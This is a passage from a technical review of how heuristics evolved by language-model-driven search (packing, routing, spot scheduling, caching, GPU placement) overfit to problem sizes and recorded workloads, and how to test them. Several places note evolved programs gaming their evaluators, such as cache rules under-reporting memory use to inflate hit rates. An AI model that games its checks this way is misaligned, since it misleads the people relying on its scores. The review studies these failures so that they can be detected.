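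Liu and colleagues also report what looks like extreme overfitting to one size. EoC, the heuristic from the search without verbal descriptions, had an excess of 3.23% in the scored setting, 24.55% with 10,000 items and 148.63% with 1,000 items. The last figure means almost one bin per item. However, the printed code for EoC cannot behave like this in the usual packing program. It gives every empty bin a score of minus infinity, so it opens a new bin only when an item fits in no open one. Any two bins filled this way together hold more than one bin's capacity, since otherwise the first item in the later bin would have fitted into the earlier one. The excess can therefore hardly exceed 100%. The published figures probably come from a different version of the code or a fault in the test, so they are weak evidence about EoC, but they are a good reason to check surprising size effects against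 the code.

Chen and colleagues used the same kind of grid to test newer search methods, all running on the language model Qwen2.5-Max. Their own rules had an excess of 0.39% to 2.19% across all settings. The rules from ReEvo, a method in which the language model comments on earlier candidates before writing new ones, did much worse at capacities other than the one used for scoring.

| Items | ReEvo, capacity 100 | ReEvo, capacity 300 | ReEvo, capacity 500 | Best-fit, capacity 300 |
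|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.63% | 7.34% | 5.92% | 4.48% |
| 5,000 | 0.78% | 4.47% | 3.24% | 3.83% |
| 10,000 | 0.35% | 4.05% | 2.79% | 3.87% |

ReEvo's rules do worse than best-fit at every length when the capacity is 300, but better at the two longer lengths when it is 500. Testing only the smallest and largest capacities would have missed the range where the rules do worst. Each figure is an average over the rules from three searches, so one bad rule could account for much of the loss.

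A grid like this can reveal constants tied to the scale and start-up losses on lists of more than 1,000 items, but not how a rule performs on shorter lists, where those losses matter most. All its lists also come from one family of distributions. EoH beats best-fit in all 15 settings of its grid, but best-fit ranked well ahead of EoH on the varied datasets of Sim and colleagues.

### Routing heuristics and running time

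Routing studies run similar size tests on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Many searches evolve a function that builds the trip by repeatedly choosing the next city. Small maps reduce the computing time the search needs. *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026) describes heuristics that were evolved on maps of 50 cities and also beat those of two rival searches on maps of 200. The same was true for delivery routes with vehicles of limited capacity.

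Other heuristics get worse as problems grow. *SimpleEvol* compares evolved heuristics on maps from TSPLIB, a public collection. On a map of 51 cities, FunSearch's heuristic produced a trip 7% longer than the reference, the best result of any method. Its trips were 13% and 14% longer on two maps of 100 cities, and 28% to 33% longer on three maps of 299 to 417 cities. SimpleEvol's own heuristic produced trips 10% to 12% longer than the reference on all six maps.

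TSPLIB maps differ in layout as well as size, and layout can matter more. Chen and colleagues' heuristic produced tours 10% longer than the reference on one TSPLIB map of 100 cities, 32% longer on another of the same size, and 8% longer on a map of 493 cities. Random maps of several sizes from a single generator isolate the effect of size better.

Chen and colleagues ran such a test on 100 random maps of each size and also reported running times. The gap in the table is the extra length compared with solutions from LKH3, a strong hand-written solver.

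| Method | Gap, 50 cities | Gap, 200 cities | Time, 50 cities | Time, 200 cities | Growth in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | 12.8% | 16.7% | 1.4 s | 78 s | 56 times |
| ReEvo | 10.2% | 14.9% | 21.5 s | 3,013 s | 140 times |
| HSEvo | 10.5% | 13.6% | 89.5 s | 24,835 s | 277 times |
| HiFo-Prompt | 6.6% | 8.9% | 245 s | 16,099 s | 66 times |
| LKH3 | 0% | 0% | 323 s | 6,312 s | 20 times |

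HiFo-Prompt's heuristics scale well in terms of gaps, but their running time grows faster than LKH3's. They are faster than LKH3 on 50 cities but take 2.5 times as long on 200, where their trips are still 9% longer. If time grows as $n^p$, then $p=\ln(\text{growth})/\ln 4$ for a fourfold increase in size. This gives about 2.1 for LKH3, 3.0 for HiFo-Prompt and 4.1 for HSEvo. These exponents are more comparable than the absolute times, which depend heavily on the programming language and the machine. A heuristic that always goes to the nearest unvisited city has an exponent of about 2.

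Under a fixed time limit, a heuristic that needs more time on larger problems can appear to be a poor one. Chen and colleagues also tested heuristics that guide a local search, which makes small changes to a complete trip to improve it. On 500 cities, all four evolved methods took between 1,100 and 1,106 seconds, which suggests they hit a time limit. Their gaps were 1.5% to 2.5%, compared with less than 0.1% on 100 cities. Part of that increase may be due to insufficient time on the larger maps.

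Packing rules can also become slow on larger problems. Best-fit can keep its bins sorted by free space and quickly find the one that fits an item most tightly. c14 compares each bin with its neighbour in the list, so a straightforward program scores every bin for every item, and doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the work.

### When one size is the purpose

Some searches are limited to a fixed problem size because a larger program uses the result as a component. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, searched for short sorting routines in assembly code, including routines for exactly three or five elements. A general sorting program can split a long list into small pieces and call such a routine on each piece, so these fixed-size routines are useful for sorting lists of any length.

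A fixed size also makes complete testing possible. If a routine only compares and moves elements, its behaviour depends only on their relative order. Five elements have 120 possible orders if they are all different, or 541 if ties are allowed, and a test can run them all. Passing every case proves that the short routine sorts correctly, but doesn't show how much time it saves in a long sort. If the short routines take 5% of the total time, making them 1.5 times as fast shortens the whole sort by less than 2%.

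On AI chips, a program called a kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into blocks, or tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip's memory, so the kernel needs a heuristic that works for many sizes. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a search for such a heuristic for a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. They collected real input shapes from the kernel's users, scored candidates on half of them and kept the other half for testing.

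The discovered heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-designed heuristic did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That average is "across all kernels", and Novikov and colleagues give no separate figure for the held-out half. If the halves were equally large, speedups of 30% on the shapes used in the search and 16% on the held-out shapes would produce the same average. Separate figures would have shown whether the heuristic had overfitted.

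Because the shapes in both halves came from the same users, the split mainly tests the heuristic on shapes similar to those used in the search. A future model could have larger matrices than any in the collection. Holding back the largest shapes, or every shape from one model, would test that case. A poor choice of tiles only slows the multiplication and doesn't change the answer.

In a more specialized result from the same white paper, AlphaEvolve rewrote the compiled code of an attention kernel, a central part of a language model, for one heavily used configuration and made it 32% faster. Human experts confirmed that the code was correct for all possible inputs. Optimizing for one configuration is reasonable when a company runs it constantly, but the speedup would need to be measured again for any other configuration.

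### A test protocol for size

A test should include problems both smaller and larger than those used to score the heuristic during the search. The table gives an example for a packing rule scored on lists of 5,000 items at capacity 100.

| Test | Example | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled copies | all sizes and the capacity times 2 and times 10 | constants tied to the units |
| Below the scored range | 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 items | start-up costs |
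| Inside the scored range | new lists of 5,000 items | luck on the scoring lists |
| Above the scored range | 20,000 and 100,000 items | waste that grows with length, slow code |
| Capacity alone | capacity 200 and 400 with the original items | dependence on the number of items per bin |

If the search used several sizes, the inside test should include sizes between them. In every row except the last, the item distribution should stay the same relative to the capacity, so that any change in the result is due to size. Short lists need many repetitions, because a difference of one bin is about 2.5% of the total number of bins for a list of 100 items. Packing a thousand such lists takes no more work than packing one list of 100,000 items.

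The most useful plot shows the advantage over best-fit against the number of items on a logarithmic scale. Plotting bins saved as well as percentages also helps, because the line $A(n)=rn-u$ then gives the initial loss, $u$, and the break-even length, $u/r$, which users can compare with the lengths of the lists they expect to pack. A curve that rises and then falls is a reason not to extrapolate past the largest test.

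A second plot should show running time over the same sizes, with both axes logarithmic, so that the slope is the exponent $p$. The baseline should run on the same machine and preferably be written in the same programming language. If the discovered rule is slower, the baseline should also get the extra time to make the comparison fair, for instance to improve its solution by local search.

*Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) follows a similar plan for routing heuristics that repeatedly remove part of a solution and rebuild it. The search uses small and medium maps, and a separate test set includes larger ones. To save time, the evaluator first screens every candidate on the smallest maps and drops the weak ones. In a packing search, that step could eliminate every rule that performs poorly at the start of a list and makes up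 for it only on lists longer than those used for screening. The screening lists should therefore be long enough for any rule worth keeping to more than make up for its poor start, or the threshold for passing should be lenient.

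## Scheduling rules fitted to recorded workloads

Researchers who evolve packing rules can generate unlimited new lists of items, but those who evolve rules for a data centre, a cache or a cloud account usually have only traces of past workloads. The evaluator replays each trace in a simulator, calls the candidate rule whenever a decision is due, updates the simulated machines and measures how well the rule performed. However, performance on past traces can be a poor guide to performance on future workloads.

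One problem with recorded workloads is that there are few of them. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026), a study of caches for language model services, compares the available traces in its field. One covers the sessions of 43 developers, and another consists of four separate two-hour windows, which are too short to contain a daily cycle.

Traces cut from the same long recording are correlated, so they provide less information than the same number of independent traces. Suppose someone records 10 cloud regions for a year and cuts the recordings into 520 weekly traces. If a rule's gains in any two weeks from the same region have a correlation of 0.2, the 520 traces provide only about as much information as $520/(1+51\times0.2)\approx46$ independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if all 520 were independent is less than a third as wide as it should be.

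A trace records how a workload behaved under the rule in use at the time. A program that waits for data before requesting more would send its next request sooner if it had a better cache, but replaying the trace keeps the original timing. Similarly, a record of when cheap machines were available does not show what would happen if thousands of customers adopted the same rule and competed for them.

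Finally, the simulator leaves things out. An error that shifts every candidate's score equally does not change their ranking, but one that affects some candidates more than others can reverse it. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, altered one computation at a time in a simulator of language model serving. They built 29 pairs of workloads for which the altered simulator selected the same design on both workloads, while the original simulator selected that design on only one. They searched for such pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how common these reversals are.

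Hwang and colleagues also tested whether language models could tell the two cases apart. Always trusting the altered simulator scores 50%. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 scored 66% and 67%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost as well as they did with the unaltered simulator. Asking one of the strongest models to review a simulator's recommendation may therefore be worthwhile, though even these models sometimes rejected correct recommendations.

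### Cheap machines and a deadline

Cloud providers sell spare capacity as spot machines, which are typically 60% to 90% cheaper than regular, on-demand ones. The provider can take a spot machine back at any time, and moving a job to another machine takes setup time. The "Can't Be Late" problem is to finish a job by a deadline at the lowest cost.

The best published rule, Uniform Progress, is human-designed and compares a job's progress with a steady schedule. For example, a job that needs 12 hours of computing within 24 hours should have completed 3 hours of work by hour 6.

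1. If the job is behind schedule, use a spot machine if there is one, and otherwise an on-demand machine.
2. If the job is on schedule and already on an on-demand machine, stay there until it is ahead by two setup times.
3. Otherwise, use a spot machine if there is one, and wait if there is none.

The weakness is in the first step. Suppose spot machines are 70% cheaper but appear for only 15 minutes in every hour, and each setup takes 12 minutes, which the customer pays for. A job that is behind schedule spends 12 minutes on setup and 3 minutes working on the spot machine, then moves to an on-demand machine for another 12 minutes of setup and 33 minutes of work. The hour costs 82.5% as much as an on-demand hour but yields only 36 minutes of work. Per unit of work, this is 37.5% more expensive than never using spot machines.

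In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for a better rule. The search ran for 400 iterations, took five hours and cost less than $20. The winning rule tracks recent spot availability and classifies it as stable, moderate or unstable. It takes a spot machine only if it looks likely to last, and otherwise waits for a better one if there is enough time. When time gets short, it moves to an on-demand machine and stays there until the situation improves. On average, it saved 7% more than Uniform Progress, and up to 16.7% more on a single trace.

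Because the rule measures availability while it runs, it can adapt to some patterns absent from the search traces. But the search also chose how much availability history to keep and how much spare time to require in each class, and these choices can overfit to the recorded regions. If spot machines in a new region usually disappear just after they start to look stable, the rule will keep moving to them at the wrong moment.

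Even if the evolved rule is overfitted, it should still meet the deadline, because it switches to an on-demand machine when the remaining time is no longer than the time the job still needs, and the problem assumes that on-demand machines are always available. However, this check is part of the evolved code, so a search could weaken it without missing a deadline on any scored trace. Enforcing the deadline in fixed code would be safer, as with bin capacity.

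### Does the rule need many traces?

Cheng and colleagues recommend diverse traces, citing an experiment on this problem. They used 30% of the traces for training and 70% for testing, then ran the search once on all the training traces and once on only 3% of them, about 0.9% of the whole collection. They report that limiting the evaluation to a single availability pattern led to worse performance on other workloads.

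The figure for this experiment shows no obvious loss. It plots the savings of the evolved rule, Uniform Progress and a simple greedy rule for jobs that need different shares of the time before the deadline. In *Let the Barbarians In*, an extended version of the study from December, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that the curves have similar shapes and the three rules keep the same order for both amounts of training data. Yet they repeat the claim that a single pattern degraded performance. Both statements could be true if the curves average over many traces and the losses occur in only a few. As published, though, the experiment suggests that very few traces were enough to find a rule with good average savings.

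The October paper does not report how many spot rules failed on unseen availability patterns or how much they lost. It mentions these rules in a classification of failures based on 420 search records, which a language model judged.

| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime errors | about a third | code that does not run or fit the evaluator; exceeding time, memory or other limits |
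| Search failures | about half | settling too early on one approach; repeating near-identical programs; contradictory or random edits |
| Algorithm failures | the remainder, about a sixth | ignoring constraints; shallow changes; overfitting; exploiting loopholes in the evaluator |

Overfitting is one of four types in the smallest group, but its true share could be considerably higher. The record of a search shows crashes, but overfitting shows up only when someone runs the program on other traces.

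### The December rerun

In December, Cheng and colleagues repeated the search with three systems and two language models, running each combination three times for 100 iterations. The table shows the average cost of the resulting rules relative to Uniform Progress.

| Search system | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 10.8% higher | 5.6% higher |
| ShinkaEvolve | 5.4% higher | 3.3% higher |
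| GEPA | 2.5% lower | 5.9% lower |

Four of the six combinations produced rules that were worse on average than the human-designed one. The headline result, an average gain of 6% and up to 35% on a single trace, comes from the best combination. Its three runs differed little, so its lead is not due to one lucky run. OpenEvolve, which had won in October, now lost with both models. It had a quarter as many iterations, and the October winner had appeared at iteration 389.

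In both studies, the evaluator used a sample of 30% of the traces in each configuration, meaning each combination of settings such as region, type of machine and setup time. The final figures cover the full set of traces, including the ones that guided the search. If $g_s$ is the average gain on the search traces and $g_u$ the average gain on the unseen ones, the reported gain is

$$G=0.3\,g_s+0.7\,g_u.$$

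The October figures rule out the worst case, in which the gain on unseen traces is zero. No single trace showed a gain above 16.7%, so the average gain on the search traces, $g_s$, cannot exceed 16.7%. With $G=7\%$, the average gain on unseen traces must have been at least $(7-0.3\times16.7)/0.7\approx2.8\%$. The same calculation gives no useful limit for December, because the largest gain on a single trace was 35%. An average gain of 20% on the search traces and nothing on the others would also produce the reported 6%. Such a large difference is unlikely, but reporting separate averages for the two groups would have shown whether it occurred, with no extra work. The published figures also don't show whether the 35% trace was used in the search.

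Even a result on only the other 70% of the traces would not show how the rule performs in a new region or a later year. The sample includes traces from every configuration, so the unseen traces come from regions and machine types that the search had already used.

The amount of feedback given to the language model also mattered. With only the total cost as feedback, the search reduced costs by 7.7%. Feedback on the five worst scenarios raised the reduction to 13.0%, but a detailed breakdown of every trace lowered it to 10.2%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting. That is plausible, since a model given every trace can write code for individual ones, but a long report could also obscure the main problem.

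### The rule for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, has been through a much harder test. A machine that runs out of memory cannot accept more jobs, so its idle processor capacity is stranded. Borg first determines which machines can run a job, then ranks them with a priority function. AlphaEvolve rewrote only this function, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not assign a job to a machine that cannot run it.

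Let $c$ be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ the fraction of its free memory. The discovered score is

$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The first two terms favour machines with more free processors and memory. The sum of the last two is smallest when $c=m$, so they favour machines whose free processors and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 32 GB free scores −3.25, while one with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, so the job goes to the machine with less free memory. A second identical job would fill that machine exactly, whereas two such jobs on the other machine would use all its free processors and leave 16 GB of memory unused.

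The formula has no thresholds, and its choices do not depend on the units used to measure memory. It therefore has far fewer ways to fit the details of particular traces than a rule with a dozen tuned constants.

Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules in a simulator fed with historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. They then tested the best one on an unseen set of recent workloads, where it beat the rule in use, and Google deployed it in all its data centres. Measurements after deployment confirmed the simulated results. On average, the rule continuously recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise be stranded.

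This is stronger evidence than a replay because the jobs were new and the machines were real. The measurement would have included the effects of any change in users' behaviour in response to the new rule, and of anything important the simulator had left out. However, the white paper does not explain how the 0.7% was calculated. A comparison of the months before and after the change could confuse the effect of the rule with a change in the mix of jobs. A comparison with data centres that still used the old rule would avoid this, but would be possible only until they had all switched.

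### Cache rules evolved on a single trace

A cache is a small, fast store for data that a program may need again. When it is full, an eviction rule determines what to discard, and each request for something no longer in the cache is a miss. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, deliberately evolved each rule on a single recorded workload, or trace. They ran eight searches of 500 candidates each. Four used traces from CloudPhysics, a collection of week-long recordings from 105 virtual machines, and four used traces from 14 Microsoft servers.

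Every rule matched or beat all 14 conventional algorithms on the trace it was fitted to. The four CloudPhysics rules beat every conventional algorithm on 48%, 42%, 31% and 14% of the traces in their collection. The four Microsoft rules did so on 64%, 57%, 57% and 21% of the traces in theirs.

These percentages are better than they look, because a rule had to beat whichever conventional algorithm was best on each trace. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ran 17 existing algorithms on 106 CloudPhysics traces, and none was the best on even half of them. But for a user who wants one rule for all machines, GDSF, a hand-designed algorithm, was still the best choice on average in both collections. The percentages also varied widely, from 14% to 48%, depending on which trace the search used.

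Dwivedula and colleagues take these results as a sign that their rules do not overfit to a single trace. If the rules are meant to work across the whole collection, the rule that won on only 14% of the traces did overfit. But they designed each rule for one machine, so the relevant test is how well it performs on that machine the following week. They could have approximated this test by searching on the first five days of each trace and testing on the last two.

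The best-documented rule adds 20 points for each time the program has used an object and subtracts one point for every 300 units of time since the last use, so one extra use offsets 6,000 units of time. The effect of this age penalty depends on the machine. It is at most 2 points on a busy machine that replaces its whole cache within 600 units, but it can outweigh everything else on a slow one. Other parts of the rule adapt to a new machine automatically because they compare an object with the rest of the cache, for example by checking whether it is among the largest quarter.

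Testing on new traces does not expose loopholes in the evaluator. In *Vulcan*, a search that could edit the whole cache program produced several rules, including the top scorer, that reported 16 bytes of bookkeeping per object but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let them store more objects than the cache could hold, which raised their hit rates. A real cache with fixed memory would have exposed the error.

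Workloads can also change in kind. Language model services now cache the results of processing the beginnings of prompts, because many requests begin with the same text. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* replayed two new recordings of such services with 14 eviction algorithms, from the classic rule of discarding whatever has gone unused longest to recent ones designed for this purpose. None of the sophisticated mechanisms fundamentally solved the eviction problem. People designed all 14 algorithms, so the difficulty is not specific to evolved rules. However, a search that uses only older storage traces has no information about the new workload.

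### Three ways to split traces

The choice of which traces to hold back determines what a test can show.

| Split | What the researcher holds back | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random share of the traces | Was the gain just luck on the search traces? |
| By source | every trace from certain regions, customers or machines | Will the rule work in places that the search never used? |
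| By time | everything recorded after a certain date | Will the rule keep working? |

A test on a random split is the easiest to pass. If the search uses a random 30% of a region's weekly traces, 51% of the other weeks are next to at least one week used in the search. Anything unusual at that time probably affected both weeks, so a rule that fits one is likely to do well on the other.

Splitting by source removes this overlap, but the sample size is then the number of sources. Holding back 3 of 10 regions gives three largely independent results, however many weeks of data each region contains. The researcher can test on more regions by repeating the search several times with different regions held back. Events that affect all regions at once, such as a holiday or a new product, still appear on both sides of the split.

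Splitting the workload by time comes closest to how people use a rule, since they choose it before they see the workload. Leaving a gap of a week or two between the search period and the test period keeps a long job or a temporary shortage from affecting both. Testing the rule separately on each later month is more useful than computing a single average, because it shows how quickly the advantage fades and how often a new search might be needed.

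The published studies differ in which of these questions they answer. The "Can't Be Late" studies split the data randomly within each configuration, then mixed the two parts in the final score. The cache study tested its rules on other machines, which is a split by source. The Borg test on recent workloads looks like a split by time, although Novikov and colleagues do not say whether all of those workloads were later than the search data. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that choose which parts of a prompt a language model keeps in memory. The surviving rules are checked on held-out parts of the benchmarks before the full evaluation. This helps guard against choosing rules that scored well by luck, but it reveals little about how they would perform on a different kind of prompt.

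For a rule that will run in many places for a long time, the best single test combines the last two splits by using later traces from sources the search never used. This test still covers only recorded conditions, so traces built to make the rule fail are a useful addition.

### Release in stages

Tests should become more realistic and use more resources as the number of candidates falls. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with simple cost models, then moving to increasingly detailed simulators, emulators and finally the real system. For a scheduling rule, testing on the real system can have several stages.

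1. Run the new rule on live inputs without acting on its decisions. This reveals crashes, slow decisions and how often it disagrees with the old rule, but not whether its choices are better.
2. Use it on a few randomly chosen clusters, with an automatic return to the old rule if costs or delays exceed a set limit.
3. Extend it in steps, but leave a small random group of clusters on the old rule.

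The trial in the second stage needs enough clusters to detect a small gain. Suppose the stranded share of capacity varies between clusters with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Detecting an improvement of 0.7 points with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, would take about 128 clusters in each group. The researcher could instead compare each cluster's change from its own earlier level. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about ten clusters in each group are enough.

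Comparison with the group that stays on the old rule is also the best way to monitor for drift, a gradual change in the workload that makes the new rule less suitable. If performance worsens in both groups, the workload has become harder to schedule, but if it worsens only under the new rule, that rule is losing its advantage. When a control group is impractical, replaying each week's trace with both rules gives a weaker version of the same comparison.

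An alarm should be based on an average of several weeks rather than a single week. Suppose the new rule normally saves 6%, with a weekly standard deviation of 3 points. If the weeks are independent, a four-week average has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and will fall below zero by chance about once in 30,000 checks. If the true saving drops to −3%, the first four-week average that includes only weeks after the drop has about a 98% probability of being below zero.

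Dwivedula and colleagues distinguish such gradual changes from obvious ones, such as replacing hard disks with solid-state drives, after which an engineer can start a new search. For gradual changes, they propose that the monitoring system start the search automatically. They would keep the existing rule running until a better one is ready, and store every rule in a library in case its conditions return. If the existing rule now performs worse than the rule it replaced, it makes more sense to go back to the earlier rule during the search. The search should leave out the most recent weeks of recorded data, because only those weeks can be used to test whether the new rule suits the changed workload.

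## Searching for inputs where the new program loses

Recorded workloads contain only what has already happened, and an average over them can look good even if the new program occasionally fails badly. Suppose a rule cuts costs by 5% on 99.5% of workloads and doubles them on the rest, for an average saving of almost 4.5%. A test on 100 random workloads has a 61% chance of including none of the bad ones, and a test needs about 600 workloads for a 95% chance of including at least one.

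*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in rules that admit requests to a batch on a graphics processor (GPU). Requests arrive one at a time, and the rule must accept or reject each one without knowing how many will follow. The baseline accepts them in order of arrival until the batch is full. The searches used two days of traces from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the tests used five later days. Rules evolved for the best average gain admitted 30% more value than the baseline but did worse on 7.5% of the request streams. Averaged over the worst 5% of streams, the loss was 9.2% of the baseline's average value.

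Most of the losses occurred on short streams. The evolved rules reject low-value requests to leave room for higher-value ones, so capacity goes unused if the stream ends early. The packing rule c12 loses to best-fit on short lists for a similar reason.

### The old program as the yardstick

Differential testing runs the old and new programs on the same valid input and compares the results, so an input that is hard for both does not count against the new one. This comparison does not require the best possible answer, which can take hours to compute. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to define four kinds of weakness.

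| Weakness | What happens on the same valid input |
|---|---|
| Correctness | the new program crashes or returns an invalid result, and the old one succeeds |
| Time | the new program takes more than $F_t$ times as long |
| Memory | the new program's peak memory is more than $F_m$ times as high |
| Quality | the new program's solution has a lower score |

The user chooses the factors $F_t$ and $F_m$, but the quality condition has no such margin, so a single losing input means little by itself. First-fit and best-fit each beat the other on some list of four or five items, so each has a "weakness" relative to the other. The size and frequency of the losses matter more than their existence.

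Differential testing also misses any fault that the two programs share. If both choose the same bad placement, the comparison shows no difference.

### How AIChilles searches

AIChilles, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built, looks for losing inputs in five steps.

1. Extract the parameters. A parser reads the evaluator's code and lists the constants, default values and literal numbers that may describe a workload, such as the number of GPUs. Language models that did this without a parser found very different numbers of parameters from one trial to the next.
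2. Infer the valid ranges. A language model agent gives each parameter a range and adds constraints between parameters, for example that a model must fit into one GPU's memory. AIChilles then runs sample workloads on the old program. If the old program fails, the agent revises the ranges, and one revision was always enough.
3. Search for one weakness at a time. Each of four agents handles one row of the table above, and changes promising workloads to make the new program lose by more.
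4. Favour new behaviour. AIChilles counts how often each line of the new program runs. It groups workloads with similar counts, keeps only the one with the largest loss in each group, and skips workloads that repeat known behaviour.
5. Merge duplicates. Losing workloads count as one weakness if the same function dominates the new program's run. An agent then writes a short explanation of the cause, but only measurements decide whether a weakness exists.

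Counting how many times each line runs can help show when two very different workloads trigger the same fault. These counts can also reveal slowdowns that a record of which lines ran would miss, since a slowdown often comes from repeating a loop that other workloads also run, but many more times. In a comparison of three signals, line counts helped find more distinct weaknesses than execution paths or the distance between workloads.

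The merging step makes the totals somewhat arbitrary. If a programmer split one slow function into three, the same fault could count as three weaknesses. The validity check in the second step is also weak, because an old program can run without error on a workload that no user would have.

### 49 weaknesses in 30 programs

Zhou and colleagues tested programs for five tasks: ordering database transactions, balancing the load on parts of a language model, sending data between clouds, arranging table rows so that prompts share longer beginnings, and placing several models on a group of GPUs. For each task, they ran three search frameworks (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) with each of two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6). They took the highest-scoring program from each combination, 30 in all, and AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses in them. Of these, 25 concerned time, 11 memory,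 7 correctness and 6 quality.

The weaknesses varied by task and framework. All six model-placement programs had at least one weakness, and most of the quality losses occurred on that task. The transaction scheduler that AdaEvolve produced with GPT-5 had five time weaknesses and four memory weaknesses. Engram's programs had only correctness and time weaknesses. On transaction scheduling, Engram made smaller changes to the original code, while AdaEvolve rewrote the whole algorithm.

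The study also compared AIChilles with four other ways of finding losing inputs, each with a six-hour limit and five repetitions. Random fuzzing draws every parameter at random. Mutational fuzzing makes small changes to the workload with the largest loss so far. Property-based testing uses a standard Python library to look for counterexamples to the claim that the new program never loses. The fourth method gives a single agent all four weakness types in one prompt. The costs below are for model placement.

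| Method | Processor-hours | Language model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random fuzzing | 5.8 | none |
| Mutational fuzzing | 6.0 | none |
| Property-based testing | 6.7 | none |
| Single agent | 1.2 | $10.24 |
| AIChilles | 2.4 | $8.95 |

The alternatives could find crashes, but none found any quality weaknesses. AIChilles found up to 12 time weaknesses on transaction scheduling, while no alternative found more than three on any task. The single agent tended to find one crash and then keep producing variations of it. Quality losses were hard to find because they often depended on a particular combination of parameters, so changing one parameter at a time gave little guidance.

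All the methods used the parameter ranges that AIChilles had inferred, which helped the alternatives. But none of the three conventional methods, as described, used line counts to choose workloads, so part of AIChilles's lead may come from the line counts rather than its agents. Comparing AIChilles with a conventional fuzzer that also uses line counts would help test this.

### A crash with eight experts

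Some language models contain many sub-networks called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Popular experts overload their GPUs, so the serving system makes extra copies of them, called replicas. The original balancing program adds one replica at a time to the expert with the highest load per replica, recalculating the loads after each addition.

The version from AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6 saves work by assigning replicas in batches of 20. It ranks the experts once per batch and works down the list. With 8 experts and 288 replicas, the list has only 8 entries, so the program crashes when it reads the ninth. The same error can occur with other replica counts in any model that has fewer than 20 experts, if a batch contains more replicas than there are experts.

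The shortcut can also produce a worse balance without crashing. Suppose three experts have loads of 90, 20 and 10, with one replica each, and two more replicas are available. The original program gives both to the first expert, lowering the highest load per replica to 30. A program that ranks the experts once and gives a replica to each of the top two leaves the first expert with 45 per replica. In the tests, the new program's disadvantage grew with the number of experts and layers.

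Limiting the loop to the length of the list would fix the crash, but fixing the poor balance requires updating the loads within the batch. Looking for several kinds of weakness in the same code is therefore worthwhile.

### From 45 lines to 456

The model-placement task comes from a system called Prism. A GPU that serves language models needs free memory for its cache, so Prism measures the pressure on each GPU by dividing the demand for its models by its remaining memory. The original 45-line program sorts the models by demand and puts each one on the GPU with the lowest current pressure.

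OpenEvolve's 66-line replacement scans all the other GPUs for every GPU it considers, to calculate a penalty for imbalance. With $M$ models and $G$ GPUs, the number of steps grows in proportion to $MG^2$ instead of $MG$. With 100 models and 8 GPUs, that is 6,400 steps instead of 800. With the same models and 64 GPUs, it is 409,600 instead of 6,400. The program also multiplies each model's demand by its size when sorting, so it may not place small models with high demand until the best spots are taken.

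Engram's replacement has 456 lines. It tries many orders and placement rules, then improves each result by moving and swapping models between GPUs. This gives a higher score on the benchmark, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of GPUs. It also keeps a swap only if it helps immediately, so it can get stuck when reaching a good placement requires temporarily making the current one worse. On some new workloads, both replacements were slower than the original and produced worse placements.

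The extra time matters because a serving system must place models again when demand changes. Until the program finishes, the system handles the new demand with the old placement.

### Putting the check inside the search

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses, using AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6. They first added warnings about all four types of weakness to the prompt. In a separate experiment, they ran AIChilles on every candidate for 100 iterations. They gave a penalty of −100 to any candidate that lost on a valid workload, and showed the language model the workload and the type of weakness. The table shows the benchmark scores, where higher is better except for data transfer.

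| Task | Original program | Search alone | With warnings | With AIChilles | Weaknesses left with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 | time, quality |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 | time, memory |
| Expert balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 | time |
| Row ordering for prompts | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 | correctness |
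| Data transfer (cost) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 | correctness |

With warnings alone, at least one weakness remained in every task. When AIChilles was part of the loop, it found no weaknesses in the final programs, but most of the gains shrank. The improvement fell from 19% to zero in model placement and from 49% to 3.9% in transaction scheduling, but the expert-balancing score rose.

Some of the lost gains may have been real. The unrestricted transaction scheduler found better orders on the benchmark, but it used a much longer search that stored every partial schedule it examined. Some users would accept that trade, but the penalty does not allow it, because one bad workload outweighs any number of good ones. Only a program that never loses is certain to pass, and the original program always meets that condition. Model placement ended with exactly the original score, which suggests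 that the search found no other program that could pass.

The rise in the expert balancing score is harder to interpret. The losing inputs may have led the search to a better algorithm, but the experiment reports only one score for each task and method, and scores from repeated searches can differ by more than this rise.

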